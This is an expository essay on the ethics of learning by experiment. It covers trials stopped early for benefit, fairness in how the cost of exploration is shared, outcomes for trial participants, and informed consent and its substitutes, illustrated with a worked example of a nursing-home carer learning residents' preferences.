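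For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. A relative risk of 0.8 means the treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 20%. The average ratio was 0.71, so if the other trials showed a 20% reduction, the stopped trials would typically show 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

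The exaggeration depended mainly on how many *events* the stopped trial had recorded, meaning the deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes it was counting.

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks | Apparent reduction if the other trials show 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 30% |

Once the team took the number of events into account, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

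In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of four letters with a reply, several statisticians rejected the comparison. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor said it was like sorting patients into treatment groups after seeing who had recovered. Trials stop early because their results are good, so the remaining trials tend to have worse results even if every trial tests the same treatment. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes called the difference predictable and uninformative. They argued that averaging all the trials corrects for lucky results, and that leaving out the stopped ones would introduce its own bias.

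A simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* supports the first of these criticisms. The true benefit was 0.35 on the simulation's scale. Trials that reached significance showed an average benefit of 0.53, and the rest averaged 0.23. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the significant trials exaggerated the benefit by a factor of 2.3, but the actual factor was about 1.5.

Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that their conclusion didn't depend on leaving the stopped trials out. Comparing the stopped trials with all the trials together gave a ratio of 0.85, which would still make a 20% reduction look like 32%. They also doubted that an average of published trials corrects itself, since disappointing trials are less likely to be published and an early success may discourage others from running new ones.

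Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided the matching problem by simulating a million trials of drugs whose true benefits they had set. In the trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the apparent one, and the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of them. The exaggeration was much smaller in large trials, and about 250 events were enough to keep the typical error below five percentage points. These figures depend on a panel's guesses about how often new drugs work, but they suggest that small trials that stop early usually identify the better treatment while overstating its advantage.

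### Present participants and future patients

That mistake matters most to people who aren't in the trial. A participant on the worse treatment wants the trial to stop as soon as the other treatment is clearly better, but a future patient may need to know whether the benefit is large enough to justify the side effects. Bassler and colleagues point out that there may be hundreds of thousands of such patients, and that researchers, funders and journals have reasons of their own to welcome an early success.

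The conflict was acute in a trial for advanced oesophageal cancer, which compared combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy with one of these treatments alone. In one of the letters, Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney report that the researchers stopped randomizing after 90 patients whose results they could evaluate. After three years, 30% of patients on the combined treatment were alive, compared with none in the other group.

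The trial appears in the 2010 review with 106 events, and Bassler's team worry about trials that stop with fewer than 500. At the same rate, reaching 500 would have taken about 450 more patients, and about 225 of them would have had the single treatment. If the combined treatment would have kept 30% of those 225 alive for three years, getting the extra precision would have meant about 67 fewer three-year survivors. The matching trials that didn't stop early showed a slightly larger benefit, so stopping early doesn't seem to have misled anyone in this case.

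A trial of the heart drug bisoprolol in surgical patients is an example of the danger of stopping too early. Researchers stopped it after recruiting 112 of a planned 266 patients and announced a 91% reduction in deaths and heart attacks. Later studies did not confirm this result, according to HealthDay's *Too Many Drug Trials Stopped Early*. The lead researcher later lost his post over research misconduct, so chance may not fully explain the discrepancy.

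In another letter, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming suggest that the decision to stop a trial should depend on what participants stand to lose. If continuing is unlikely to cause them irreversible harm and doctors need long-term data, researchers can use very strict stopping boundaries or none. If a treatment clearly saves lives, researchers shouldn't keep assigning people to the alternative just to measure its advantage more precisely. They can correct the estimate statistically instead, although Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming admit that researchers do this less often than they should.

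Stopping one trial also doesn't guarantee that other patients will get the better treatment. Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial*, found that other researchers often publish trials of much the same question afterward. If those researchers are still randomizing patients, the first trial presumably didn't convince them.

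### When another answer would change nothing

Under boundaries for benefit, researchers stop a trial once they are confident enough that a difference exists. An agent could instead stop when no likely result would change its decision. Futility rules are similar, but they depend on whether the result could still become significant rather than on whether doctors would treat anyone differently.

Suppose the nursing home resident has one week left, and let p be the carer's probability that Routine B suits the resident. B is 5 better than A with probability p and 5 worse otherwise, so the carer should choose B if p is above 0.5. The carer can ask one more question, which the resident answers correctly 80% of the time.

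- A yes raises the probability to 0.8p/[0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]. This is above 0.5 only if p is above 0.2.
- A no lowers it to 0.2p/[0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)]. This is below 0.5 only if p is below 0.8.

The question therefore matters only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the carer would choose the same routine whatever the resident said. Within it, the answer is worth 5p − 1 if p is at most 0.5 and 4 − 5p if p is higher, so it is worth most when p is 0.5 and the carer is least certain. If the trouble of asking amounts to 0.5, the carer should ask only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

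Asking more than once can help over a wider range of p, because several answers together can change a decision that one answer can't. If the resident's errors are independent, two questions can matter whenever p is between about 0.06 and 0.94. Suppose p is 0.15. One yes isn't enough to make B the better choice, but two are. The carer could ask once, then ask again only after a yes, which would happen 29% of the time. This plan is worth 0.31 before counting the trouble of asking, so it helps overall if each question lowers the value of the week by less than about 0.24. But errors often aren't independent. A resident who has misunderstood what Routine B involves will probably misunderstand it the second time too.

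A rule based on confidence can make the carer ask too much or too little. A carer who insists on being 95% sure would keep asking at p = 0.1, even if there were time for only one question and its answer could not change the choice. With a longer stay, such a rule can make the carer stop too soon. After a single no, a carer who started at p = 0.4 is 86% sure that A is better, which is enough for a rule that requires 80%. But if the resident is staying for ten weeks and is willing to try B, the one-in-seven chance that B is better still makes a trial worthwhile.

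The starting probability already guards against a lucky early answer, so the carer doesn't need Pocock's boundary for this. From p = 0.4, a yes from a resident who is right 80% of the time raises the probability to only 73%. But how well this protects the carer depends on how accurate the starting probability is. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs worked, the typical exaggeration in stopped trials rose from 15 percentage points to 24. A carer who is too optimistic about new routines in general will likewise be too confident after the first yes.

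### What a stopping rule for values needs

Unlike a trial's stopping rule, a rule for learning about values has to cover when to start again. A drug's effect on heart attacks is unlikely to change after a trial ends, but people's preferences can. Suppose a resident comes to the home for one week each month, and the carer, considering each visit separately, is 90% sure that Routine A suits them better. If there is a 5% chance each month that the resident's preference has reversed, the probability that B is better rises from 10% to about 21% after three months. Asking one question then becomes useful again.

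The right interval depends on the topic, since older people's wishes about extending life seem to change sooner than their tastes in leisure. Some events, such as a bereavement or a resident suddenly giving up the singing group, should also reopen the question at once.

The rule also needs to limit the total burden of questions. Unlike an interim analysis, which takes nothing more from the participants, every question takes some of the resident's time and patience. Questions have to be judged together as well as individually, because the tenth interruption of the day is more annoying than the first. A limit like the "asking budget" proposed in *Vision* would make the carer save questions for choices that are both important and uncertain.

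Finally, someone other than the carer should apply the rule. Trials often have a committee for this, but a carer usually decides alone when to stop asking, and may have a favourite routine. Suppose Routine B doesn't suit the resident, who answers wrongly 20% of the time. A carer who asks again after every no and stops at the first yes has a 67% chance of hearing a yes within five questions, even if the errors are independent. A tired resident might say yes sooner to end the conversation.

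The carer hears the resident's answers, so a colleague can't hide them as a committee hides trial results from an investigator. But the carer can write down beforehand how many times they will ask and what they will do after each possible set of answers. A colleague with no stake in the choice can hold the carer to that plan or ask the questions instead. The resident should be able to end the questions at any time, or to raise the subject again long after the carer considers it settled.

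## What models and outcome data show about who bears the cost

Suppose a carer tries Routine B on a guest who is staying at the nursing home for one week, to learn what later residents with the same values would like. The guest loses 1 on average, with a 60% chance of losing 5, while each later week brings an average gain of 2. Over fifty later weeks, the trial's expected net gain is 99, but the guest goes home before the gains begin.

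The total shows that somebody should try B, but it can't be used to decide who, because it is the same whether the home draws lots among its guests or picks the one least likely to complain.

### How one group can raise another's exploration cost

Some people can end up doing more of the exploration than others even if nobody chooses them for it. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, imagine a navigation service that is learning which of two bridges is faster. Of every 400 drivers, 380 (the majority) can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 20 (the minority), 19 can reach only the bottom bridge and one can use either.

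The service uses a common type of algorithm that estimates each option optimistically, and more so when it has less data on that option. The majority gives it plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the flexible driver over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and send that driver over the top. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is faster, even though the service has more data, and helps the minority when the bottom bridge is faster.

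Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of these two results. In their example, the bridges differ by only 1/√T on a scale where a trip is worth about a half, so data from T drivers can't reliably show which is faster. The small difference also limits the harm. With a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice, and each loses 0.001 by taking the slower bridge, or 2.5 in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, add that if the difference between the bridges is fixed, the harm becomes negligible as the number of drivers grows.

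A nursing home has far fewer people to learn from. By the same formula, a difference of 0.13 could go undetected in data from sixty residents, though a resident might well notice it.

The harm also nearly disappears if people are varied enough. Raghavan and colleagues show that an algorithm that always takes its best guess can then do almost as well as any other, because choosing what looks best for one person often provides the information needed to choose for another, so nobody has to accept a worse option for the sake of later users. But the proof assumes that one formula links everyone's observable features to what suits them. A carer could rely on this result only if residents' histories and habits predicted their tastes fairly well.

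### Dividing the cost by bargaining

Baek and Farias ask how groups that learn together should share the cost of exploration. They measure a group's gain by how much less it loses than it would have lost learning alone. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that makes the product of the groups' gains as large as possible. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only division that meets four conditions:

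- No other possible division is better for one group without being worse for another.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one group's gains are measured makes no difference.
- Removing divisions that nobody would have picked makes no difference.

The third condition removes the need for a common scale between groups.

In Baek and Farias's simplest example, the two groups could be two equally full floors of a nursing home. Both floors can try a new activity that is worth 0, though nobody knows this yet. The best existing activity is worth 0.5 on the ground floor and 0.7 on the upper floor. The number of sessions needed to rule out the new activity grows with the logarithm of the time available, so the table gives long-run losses as multiples of that logarithm.

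| | Ground floor loses | Upper floor loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each floor learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

To keep the total loss lowest, the home has to run every trial session on the ground floor, where people have less to lose from a bad one. The upper floor then learns from those sessions without running any of its own. Baek and Farias prove that this is typical. In their main model, if one group's best available option is worse than every other group's, any method that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves that group with no gain from sharing data. The group is no worse off than it would be alone, but everyone else may benefit from its bad sessions.

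Sharing the burden of learning more evenly can add little to the total loss. Baek and Farias used records of 5,700 patients on warfarin to calculate how much three racial groups would lose while an algorithm learned to choose doses. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people.

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
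| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the bargaining solution, group C's gain from learning together rises from 7.6 to 24.6, while the total loss rises by only 1%. The tradeoff is not always this favorable. In random simulated cases with three groups, fairness reduced the joint gain by a median of 7%, but in cases built to be lopsided it reduced the gain by 33%, or by 52% with fifty groups.

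This approach protects groups, not the individuals in them, so early patients in group C may still suffer for the sake of later ones. If the one-week guest were a party to the bargain, they could refuse and stay on Routine A. Trying B would leave them worse off than that, so the home would have to offer them something in return.

### Why people leave exploring to others

Guests who understood all this would probably decline B and hope someone else would try it. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, study how a planner could persuade such people to explore without paying or forcing them. Their method relies on the planner knowing more than each newcomer.

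Suppose Routine A is equally likely to be worth 9 or 5, and nobody knows which. The first guest takes A, since its average of 7 is higher than B's 6, and the home learns what A is worth. If A is worth 5, the home recommends B to the second guest. If A is worth 9, the home recommends B one time in three and A otherwise.

A second guest who hears "try B" can't tell which case applies. There is a 75% chance that A is worth 5 and a 25% chance that it is worth 9, so A is worth 6 on average, the same as B, and the guest has no reason to refuse. Before hearing the recommendation, the guest expects to get 7, the same as from choosing A on their own.

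Mansour and colleagues regard this as a kind of fairness, because nobody expects to do worse by taking part. However, when the home knows that A is worth 9 and recommends B anyway, the guest loses 3 on average, and would have refused if the home had told them what it knew. A planner running a website might defend this by publishing the policy in advance, but a carer who owes each guest honest advice would find it harder to justify.

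The method also fails in the original example. Everyone already knows that A is worth 7, so the home has no private information that could make B look better to the first person who tries it. Even when the method works, the number of people needed to start exploration can grow exponentially with the number of options. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) describes a setting without this growth, but the options there must form a complete ball in a space of features, and a list of nursing home activities does not.

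*When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites a survey in which fewer than 3% of patients would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better. In *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, Li and Slivkins (2022) propose attracting patients by assigning treatments with unequal odds. Suppose the standard drug works for 50% of patients, and a new drug has a 40% chance of working for 70% of patients and a 60% chance of working for 30%. A trial that assigns the two drugs with equal odds gives each patient a 48% chance of success, so a patient who can get the standard drug elsewhere should decline.

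If a small earlier stage has shown which drug is better, the trial can give that drug to 60% of patients without revealing which it is. Each patient's chance of success then rises to 50%, just enough to make joining worthwhile, and the trial needs only about 4% more patients than one that assigns the drugs with equal odds. Li and Slivkins prove that no design that keeps patients willing to join can improve the accuracy of the estimates by more than a constant factor.

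Patients join these trials because they can't see the early data. A patient who knew the data and could get either drug would not accept a 40% chance of the worse one. If early results were that clear, they would also end clinical equipoise, so the design is easier to justify when they are only suggestive.

### Whether trial participants do worse

These models assume that somebody has to lose for others to learn. Researchers have tested whether people in trials do worse by comparing them with similar patients outside trials. Bouzalmate-Hajjaj, Massó Guijarro and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Participation in Clinical Trials*, combined six reviews of such comparisons. Participants did significantly better in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 35, with no significant difference in 264.

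Bouzalmate-Hajjaj and colleagues conclude that taking part in a trial may be beneficial, but much of the apparent advantage comes from cancer trials. In a high-quality review of general medicine, 11 comparisons favoured joining a trial, 10 favoured staying out, and 120 showed no significant difference.

Cancer trial participants have a smaller survival advantage when researchers compare them with similar patients outside the trials. *Survival Benefit Associated With Participation in Clinical Trials of Anticancer Drugs* (2024) pooled 85 comparisons and found that participants died at a 24% lower rate than patients in routine care. The difference was 15% among studies that applied the trial's entry criteria to both groups, and 9% among high-quality studies, with an uncertainty range from a 20% lower death rate to a 5% higher one. Some individual studies still report a clear benefit, such as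 *Impact of clinical trial participation on the survival of patients*, which covers women with advanced ovarian cancer.

Other reviews looked at patients who could get the same treatments outside the trial. In *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?*, 22 of 25 studies found no significant difference between randomly assigned patients and eligible patients whose treatment was chosen individually. *Outcomes of patients who participate in randomized controlled trials* (Vist, Bryant and colleagues, 2008) reports a set of 38 comparisons; participants did better in three and worse in five.

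Doctors choosing individually therefore don't seem to have done much better than random assignment. This fits Freedman's view that when the profession is divided between two treatments, a doctor's own preference is worth little to the patient.

None of these comparisons can rule out selection bias, since patients decide whether to join and doctors decide whom to invite. Suppose 60% of the patients who stay out of a trial survive. Those who join are healthier, and 65% of them would have survived outside it, but something about the trial lowers this to 60%. Researchers would see no difference in survival, even though the trial caused one extra death for every twenty participants.

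The bias can also hide a benefit of taking part, since participants may do better because staff follow a protocol, give extra care while collecting data, or behave differently when observed. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer* tried to reduce the bias by offering a trial to every eligible patient and comparing those who accepted with those who declined. Survival was similar in the two groups, but patients had still chosen which group to be in.

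Random assignment within a trial avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence about what people lose by getting the old treatment. Iskander, Moyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits and Risks of Receiving Investigational Solid Tumor Drugs*, pooled 128 cancer trials with 47,050 patients. Patients on the new drug lived about 1.2 months longer than those on the comparison treatment. About 30% of patients on the comparison treatment had a serious adverse event, and the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher with the new drug.

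Iskander and colleagues conclude that patients in the comparison groups were not meaningfully disadvantaged, but whether they were depends partly on what a patient values. On these averages, the new drug adds about 16 months of life for each extra serious adverse event. Most patients would probably accept that, but someone who cared mainly about staying out of hospital might not. The Hospitalist also notes that some comparison groups may have received less than standard care, which could inflate the survival gain.

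### Whether the uncertainty was real

If researchers usually knew which treatment was better, they would be knowingly giving half of their participants the worse one. To test whether they did know, Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues examined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients and found that new treatments did better than established ones only slightly more than half the time (University of South Florida, 2012). Djulbegovic took this as good news, because it meant that researchers didn't know in advance. *Evaluating RCTs* describes a later analysis of 860 large trials with much the same result.

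But an even split across many trials doesn't show that anyone was uncertain about a particular trial. If researchers ran fifty trials in which they correctly predicted that the new treatment would win and fifty in which they correctly predicted that it would lose, new treatments would also win half the time. Djulbegovic's figures make it unlikely that researchers routinely tested treatments they knew to be better, but a stronger test would be to record experts' forecasts before each trial and check how well they predicted the result.

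An uneven split doesn't prove wrongdoing either, because clinical equipoise allows one. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reports that researchers favoured the new treatment in 41% of comparisons in a set of American cancer trials, and that the difference was statistically significant in 24%.

Still, the figures suggest that the average participant in a medical trial gives up little in expectation. If the two treatments are equally likely to be better, and by the same amount, a patient loses nothing in expectation by getting either one. The nursing home guest is in a worse position, because B has only a 40% chance of being better.

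### Who should go first

Someone has to bear even a small expected loss. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1969 that researchers should first enlist the people who best understand and share a study's purpose and are most free to refuse. Scientists would be at the top of his list, and people who are poor, uneducated or dependent on the researchers would be near the bottom. Jonas knew that this order was inconvenient, since the people who are easiest to recruit come last. He would have allowed experiments on patients only in research on their own disease.

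His order only partly suits a nursing home. The staff could try Routine B and discover that the mornings are exhausting, but they wouldn't learn whether a resident would enjoy the routine. A resident who volunteers out of curiosity is a better choice, although someone who likes trying new things may like B more than most residents would.

Modern guidelines put more weight on *fair subject selection*, which means sharing the burdens and benefits of research equitably and justifying any exclusion. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* how leaving people out can hurt them. Researchers have usually excluded pregnant women from vaccine trials to avoid harming the fetus, and as a result these women and their babies have often gone without protection against dangerous infections. Chouldechova and Roth (2018)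 ask in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* whether one group bears too much of the burden of exploration, and whether refusing to explore creates other kinds of unfairness.

The home could also compensate whoever goes first. Giving every guest something worth 1 would cancel the expected loss, but six in ten would still end up 4 worse off. Giving 5 only to guests for whom B went badly would cost 3 on average and leave no guest worse off, and the later residents' gain of 100 would easily cover it. But the home would have to trust guests to report honestly how the week went. Mansour and colleagues add that payments may appeal most to poorer patients, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

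People who benefit from what others went through may also owe something in return. If a permanent resident has a pleasant routine because earlier residents put up with worse ones, that resident has some reason to take a turn. This argument doesn't settle how large the turn should be, and it is weaker for people whom past exploration has served badly, such as a resident whose tastes nobody has ever catered for.

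### Randomizing while respecting preferences

In 2021 the economist Yusuke Narita proposed a design that considers both what participants want and which treatment is predicted to help them. Each participant gets the same amount of imaginary money to spend on chances of getting each treatment. Popular treatments cost more, and a treatment costs less for people predicted to benefit more from it. A computer finds prices at which demand matches the places available, then assigns treatments at random using the chances people bought.

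Suppose a home has 100 residents and 50 places on each of two routines, and 80 residents prefer the first. If predicted benefits are equal, each of those 80 gets a 62.5% chance of the first routine, and the other 20 get the second for certain. But if none of those 20 gets the first routine, nobody can learn how it would suit them. Narita therefore mixes in a simple lottery. If the lottery makes up a fifth of the final odds, the 80 have a 60% chance of the routine they want and the 20 have a 90% chance. On average, 66 residents get their preferred routine, compared with 50 under a simple lottery alone.

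Researchers can still measure effects without bias, because the design assigns treatments at random among people with the same preferences and predicted effects. In a simulation based on a Kenyan trial of protecting springs from contamination, Narita found that the design was better for participants than ordinary randomization and measured the effects about as precisely.

The design seems well suited to a home that has to divide limited places among residents who can say what they want. The home still has to ask residents whether they are willing to take part. The design gives less protection to people who can't express a preference or whose preferences the staff misread, because they can't use their budgets to avoid what they would dislike.

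### People who are unusual or hard to read

An agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain will explore most on the people it understands least. Suppose a carer wants to be right at least 90% of the time about whether Routine B suits a resident. The carer reads one resident's reaction to a week of B correctly nine times in ten, so one week is enough. Another resident has dementia, and the carer reads her reactions correctly only seven times in ten. If the carer fixes the number of weeks in advance and goes by the majority of the weekly readings, this resident has to spend nine weeks on B.

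The first resident expects to lose 1 during the trial and the second expects to lose 9. Each then gains about 1.5 a week, so the first makes up the loss within a week and the second needs six weeks. If the second resident leaves or dies before then, the trial has made her worse off on average, even though the carer applied the same standard to both.

Jonas's order would put her near the end of the queue, since she may not understand the trial's purpose or be able to refuse, but the carer's uncertainty puts her at the front. She may also object in ways the carer misreads, so the exploration could continue longest for people like her, who are least able to stop it.

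Often the carer should get better at reading a resident's reactions before trying more options. If the resident's daughter could help interpret those reactions and raise the carer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, three weeks of B would be almost as informative as nine were before. Limiting how many bad weeks any one resident may have would also help, even if it left the carer less certain about some residents than others.

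Residents with unusual preferences face a different problem. Suppose nine residents in ten prefer Routine B, so the carer's best guess for every newcomer is B. A resident who would be happier with A may lose 5 every week because the carer sees no reason to check. If the carer does check, other residents' experience is little help, so this resident has to go through most of the exploration. The resident may not benefit from it if the carer is only filling gaps in the home's records.

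## What law, surveys and experiments show about consent and its substitutes

The resident with dementia may be unable to say whether she minds a trial of Routine B. An experimenter would normally have to ask her first. When researchers can't ask, or think asking would spoil the experiment, they use *consent substitutes*, such as notice with a chance to opt out or approval by representatives.

### What informed consent does

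For consent to count as informed, researchers must explain what they plan to do and why, along with the risks and alternatives. The person must understand this, be capable of deciding, and agree freely. They can change their mind later.

Consent has at least three functions:

- It protects welfare, because people know things about their own bodies, fears and plans that researchers don't.
- It respects people's control over their own lives, even when an experiment would do them no harm.
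- It exposes the researchers' reasons. An investigator who has to explain that a computer will choose the treatment can't pass this off as personal care.

Sim points out that consent loses much of its moral force if people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and that too much detail can confuse them. Studies have found that participants often misunderstand or forget what researchers told them. Any substitute should therefore be compared with consent as it works in practice.

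### When researchers may go without it

American federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform participants afterwards. A separate rule allows research without consent in some emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, when patients can't give consent and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must first consult the community and publicize the trial.

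Asking for consent can also make a result less useful. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, note that review boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials if a study of volunteers wouldn't show how a policy works when everyone is subject to it. A hospital testing safety posters, for example, would learn little about ordinary wards if only patients who liked the idea took part.

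According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run experiments without consent since at least the mid-1920s, when an investigator sent voter registration information to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarizes Stéphane Baele's objection that experiments like these treat people as means.

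MacKay and Chakrabarti argue in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* that investigators don't need individual consent for a government policy experiment if the government has a right to make policy in the area and collecting the data doesn't violate anyone's autonomy.

A trial of health insurance in Mexico shows how one of the two conditions can be met without the other. According to BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019), researchers randomly chose which areas in 74 matched pairs would get the insurance programme and better clinics. They surveyed households at the start and ten months later, and their publication mentions neither ethics review nor consent. A government may be entitled to decide where a new programme begins, but that doesn't entitle anyone to households' answers about their health and spending.

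A carer who tries Routine B only to help one resident usually isn't doing research in the legal sense, because the aim isn't to produce generalizable knowledge. The waiver rules therefore don't settle whether the carer has to ask.

### Mistaking an experiment for personal care

The *therapeutic misconception* is the belief that treatment in a trial will depend on the patient's own medical needs, when in fact the protocol determines it. A patient may have read that a computer assigns treatments at random and still assume that the doctor picked the best one for them.

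Sim thinks adaptive trials probably make the problem worse, although some researchers have suggested that they reduce it because later participants really are more likely to get the better treatment. Suppose a patient learns that they have an 80% chance of getting whichever drug is doing better. Changing odds are harder to explain than a coin toss, and the patient may take "doing better" to mean "better for me". A patient who then gets the other drug is especially likely to have misunderstood. One who gets the favoured drug may instead treat a provisional lead as proof.

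Sim also argues that results strong enough to change the odds are strong enough to share with participants, including those who joined earlier. But patients who learn they are on the less successful drug may drop out, which would make the groups harder to compare. Sim acknowledges that there may be no clear evidence on how well participants understand these trials.

A resident who thinks the carer is adapting the routine to suit them is right if the carer is responding to that resident's own reactions. The same belief is a misconception if the home uses earlier residents' results to set each newcomer's odds of getting a particular routine and describes this as a personal choice.

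### The SUPPORT dispute

In 2013 a dispute broke out over how much researchers must disclose when every option in a trial is already in ordinary use. It concerned the SUPPORT trial, which had enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature infants between 2005 and 2009. Doctors at the time generally kept such infants' blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to the lower or upper part of this range, and adjusted the monitors so that staff couldn't see which.

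In the lower group, 19.9% of infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the upper group. But severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the upper group.

The federal office that oversees research found that the consent forms had not properly warned parents about foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health and many bioethicists defended the researchers, saying that both targets were within standard care and that nobody had known one was more dangerous. Other bioethicists replied that the trial replaced doctors' judgement about each infant with a narrower target, and that its purpose was to find out how the targets affected survival and eyesight. The office later suspended its action against the trial.

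The critics seem right about the consent forms, even if the trial itself was reasonable. For every 1,000 infants, the lower oxygen target meant about 37 more deaths and 80 fewer survivors with severe eye disease. The researchers couldn't have given parents these figures in advance, but they could have explained that oxygen might affect both outcomes. Some parents would have cared more than others about avoiding blindness, so the choice of target mattered to them even though doctors agreed that both were acceptable.

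The dispute coincided with proposals for *learning health systems*, in which hospitals continually study their ordinary care and use the results to improve it. Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass, Tom Beauchamp and others argued in 2013 that patients who benefit from such a system have some duty to contribute to it. They thought simpler consent, or just public notice, could be enough for some comparisons of widely used treatments, but they would still ask for express consent when the treatments differ in ways that matter to patients.

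This exception covers almost every experiment about values. A hospital may be able to compare two similar blood pressure pills without asking each patient which they prefer, but a nursing home would compare quiet mornings with singing groups because residents care about the difference.

### What each substitute keeps

In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomly assigning patients to treatments before asking for consent. In the simplest version, researchers ask only the patients assigned to the new treatment, and everyone else gets standard care. The Boston ECMO trial used this design, so the parents of the ten infants on conventional treatment did not know that their child's treatment had been chosen at random.

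Researchers must still count patients who refuse the new treatment as members of their assigned group, or the groups will no longer be comparable. If a fifth refuse, the measured benefit shrinks to 80% of its real size, and the trial needs about 56% more participants. In a later version, researchers tell both groups which treatment they have drawn and ask everyone for consent.

Notice with opt-out depends on people seeing the notice and acting on it. Suppose 200 of a trial's 1,000 patients would refuse if asked, but only half of them read the leaflet and return the form. The trial then includes 100 people who would have said no. In a nursing home, residents with dementia would probably be heavily overrepresented among those 100.

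Representatives can examine a plan more carefully than a tired patient can. But relatives often misjudge what a patient would want, and gatekeepers such as managers and head teachers may have their own interests. A care home manager shouldn't approve an experiment on residents' behalf if its main attraction is saving staff time.

People can also agree in advance to a policy of experimenting. A resident might let the carer try one small change a month, as long as it doesn't involve early mornings and stops when the resident objects. The agreement can still guide the carer if the resident later develops dementia, though somebody should check from time to time that the resident still seems content with it.

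Finally, researchers can tell people about an experiment afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends this when telling people in advance would distort the results. A resident who learns of a trial afterwards can ask the carer to destroy the notes, but can't undo the week spent in it.

| Substitute | Protects welfare | Respects control | Exposes the reasons |
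|---|---|---|---|
| Zelen's first design | Only for those asked | Only for those asked | Only to those asked |
| Notice with opt-out | If people can judge the risk | If they see the notice and can act on it | Yes, to those who read it |
| Representatives | If they are informed and impartial | Little, unless the person chose them | To the representatives |
| Consent to a policy | Through the limits it sets | Yes, in general terms | In general terms |
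| Debriefing | Too late for this experiment | Only over what happens to the data | Yes, but late |

Combining substitutes can fill some of the gaps. For a resident who can't answer, the home could follow limits the resident set earlier, ask the daughter to approve each trial, and stop at any sign of distress.

### Whether people dislike experiments

Legal scholar Michelle Meyer (2015) argued that people notice the risk and unequal power when a company compares policies A and B, but not when powerful people impose an untested A on everyone. She called this unfair standard the "A/B illusion" and argued that the experiment, even without consent, is sometimes more ethical than imposing A.

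*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read a short story about a decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 on average and displaying it on posters scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored only 2.74. Random assignment therefore scored 0.94 standard deviations below badges and 1.32 below posters, both large effects.

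The average gap was 0.44 in six scenarios outside medical care, such as retirement plans and self-driving cars. A seventh, about basic income, showed no significant gap. Health professionals reacted much like other people, with gaps of about 0.86 in two medical scenarios. They worked for Geisinger, an American health system where 98% of respondents to an earlier survey had agreed that a learning health system was necessary for good care.

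All the stories left out whether anyone would ask for consent. In the four studies where the team analysed written comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

Six studies of corporate experiments led Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn to the opposite conclusion. They report in *Critical Condition* that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception or lacked consent. If people objected to one of the policies, they objected to the experiment too, but less strongly than to the policy itself.

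Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explain the conflict in *Experimentation Aversion* with a hypothetical example in which 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is a problem for 30% of people, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that assigns people one or the other is a problem for 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

The figures that Meyer and colleagues published for the seven scenarios outside medical care are compatible with this explanation.

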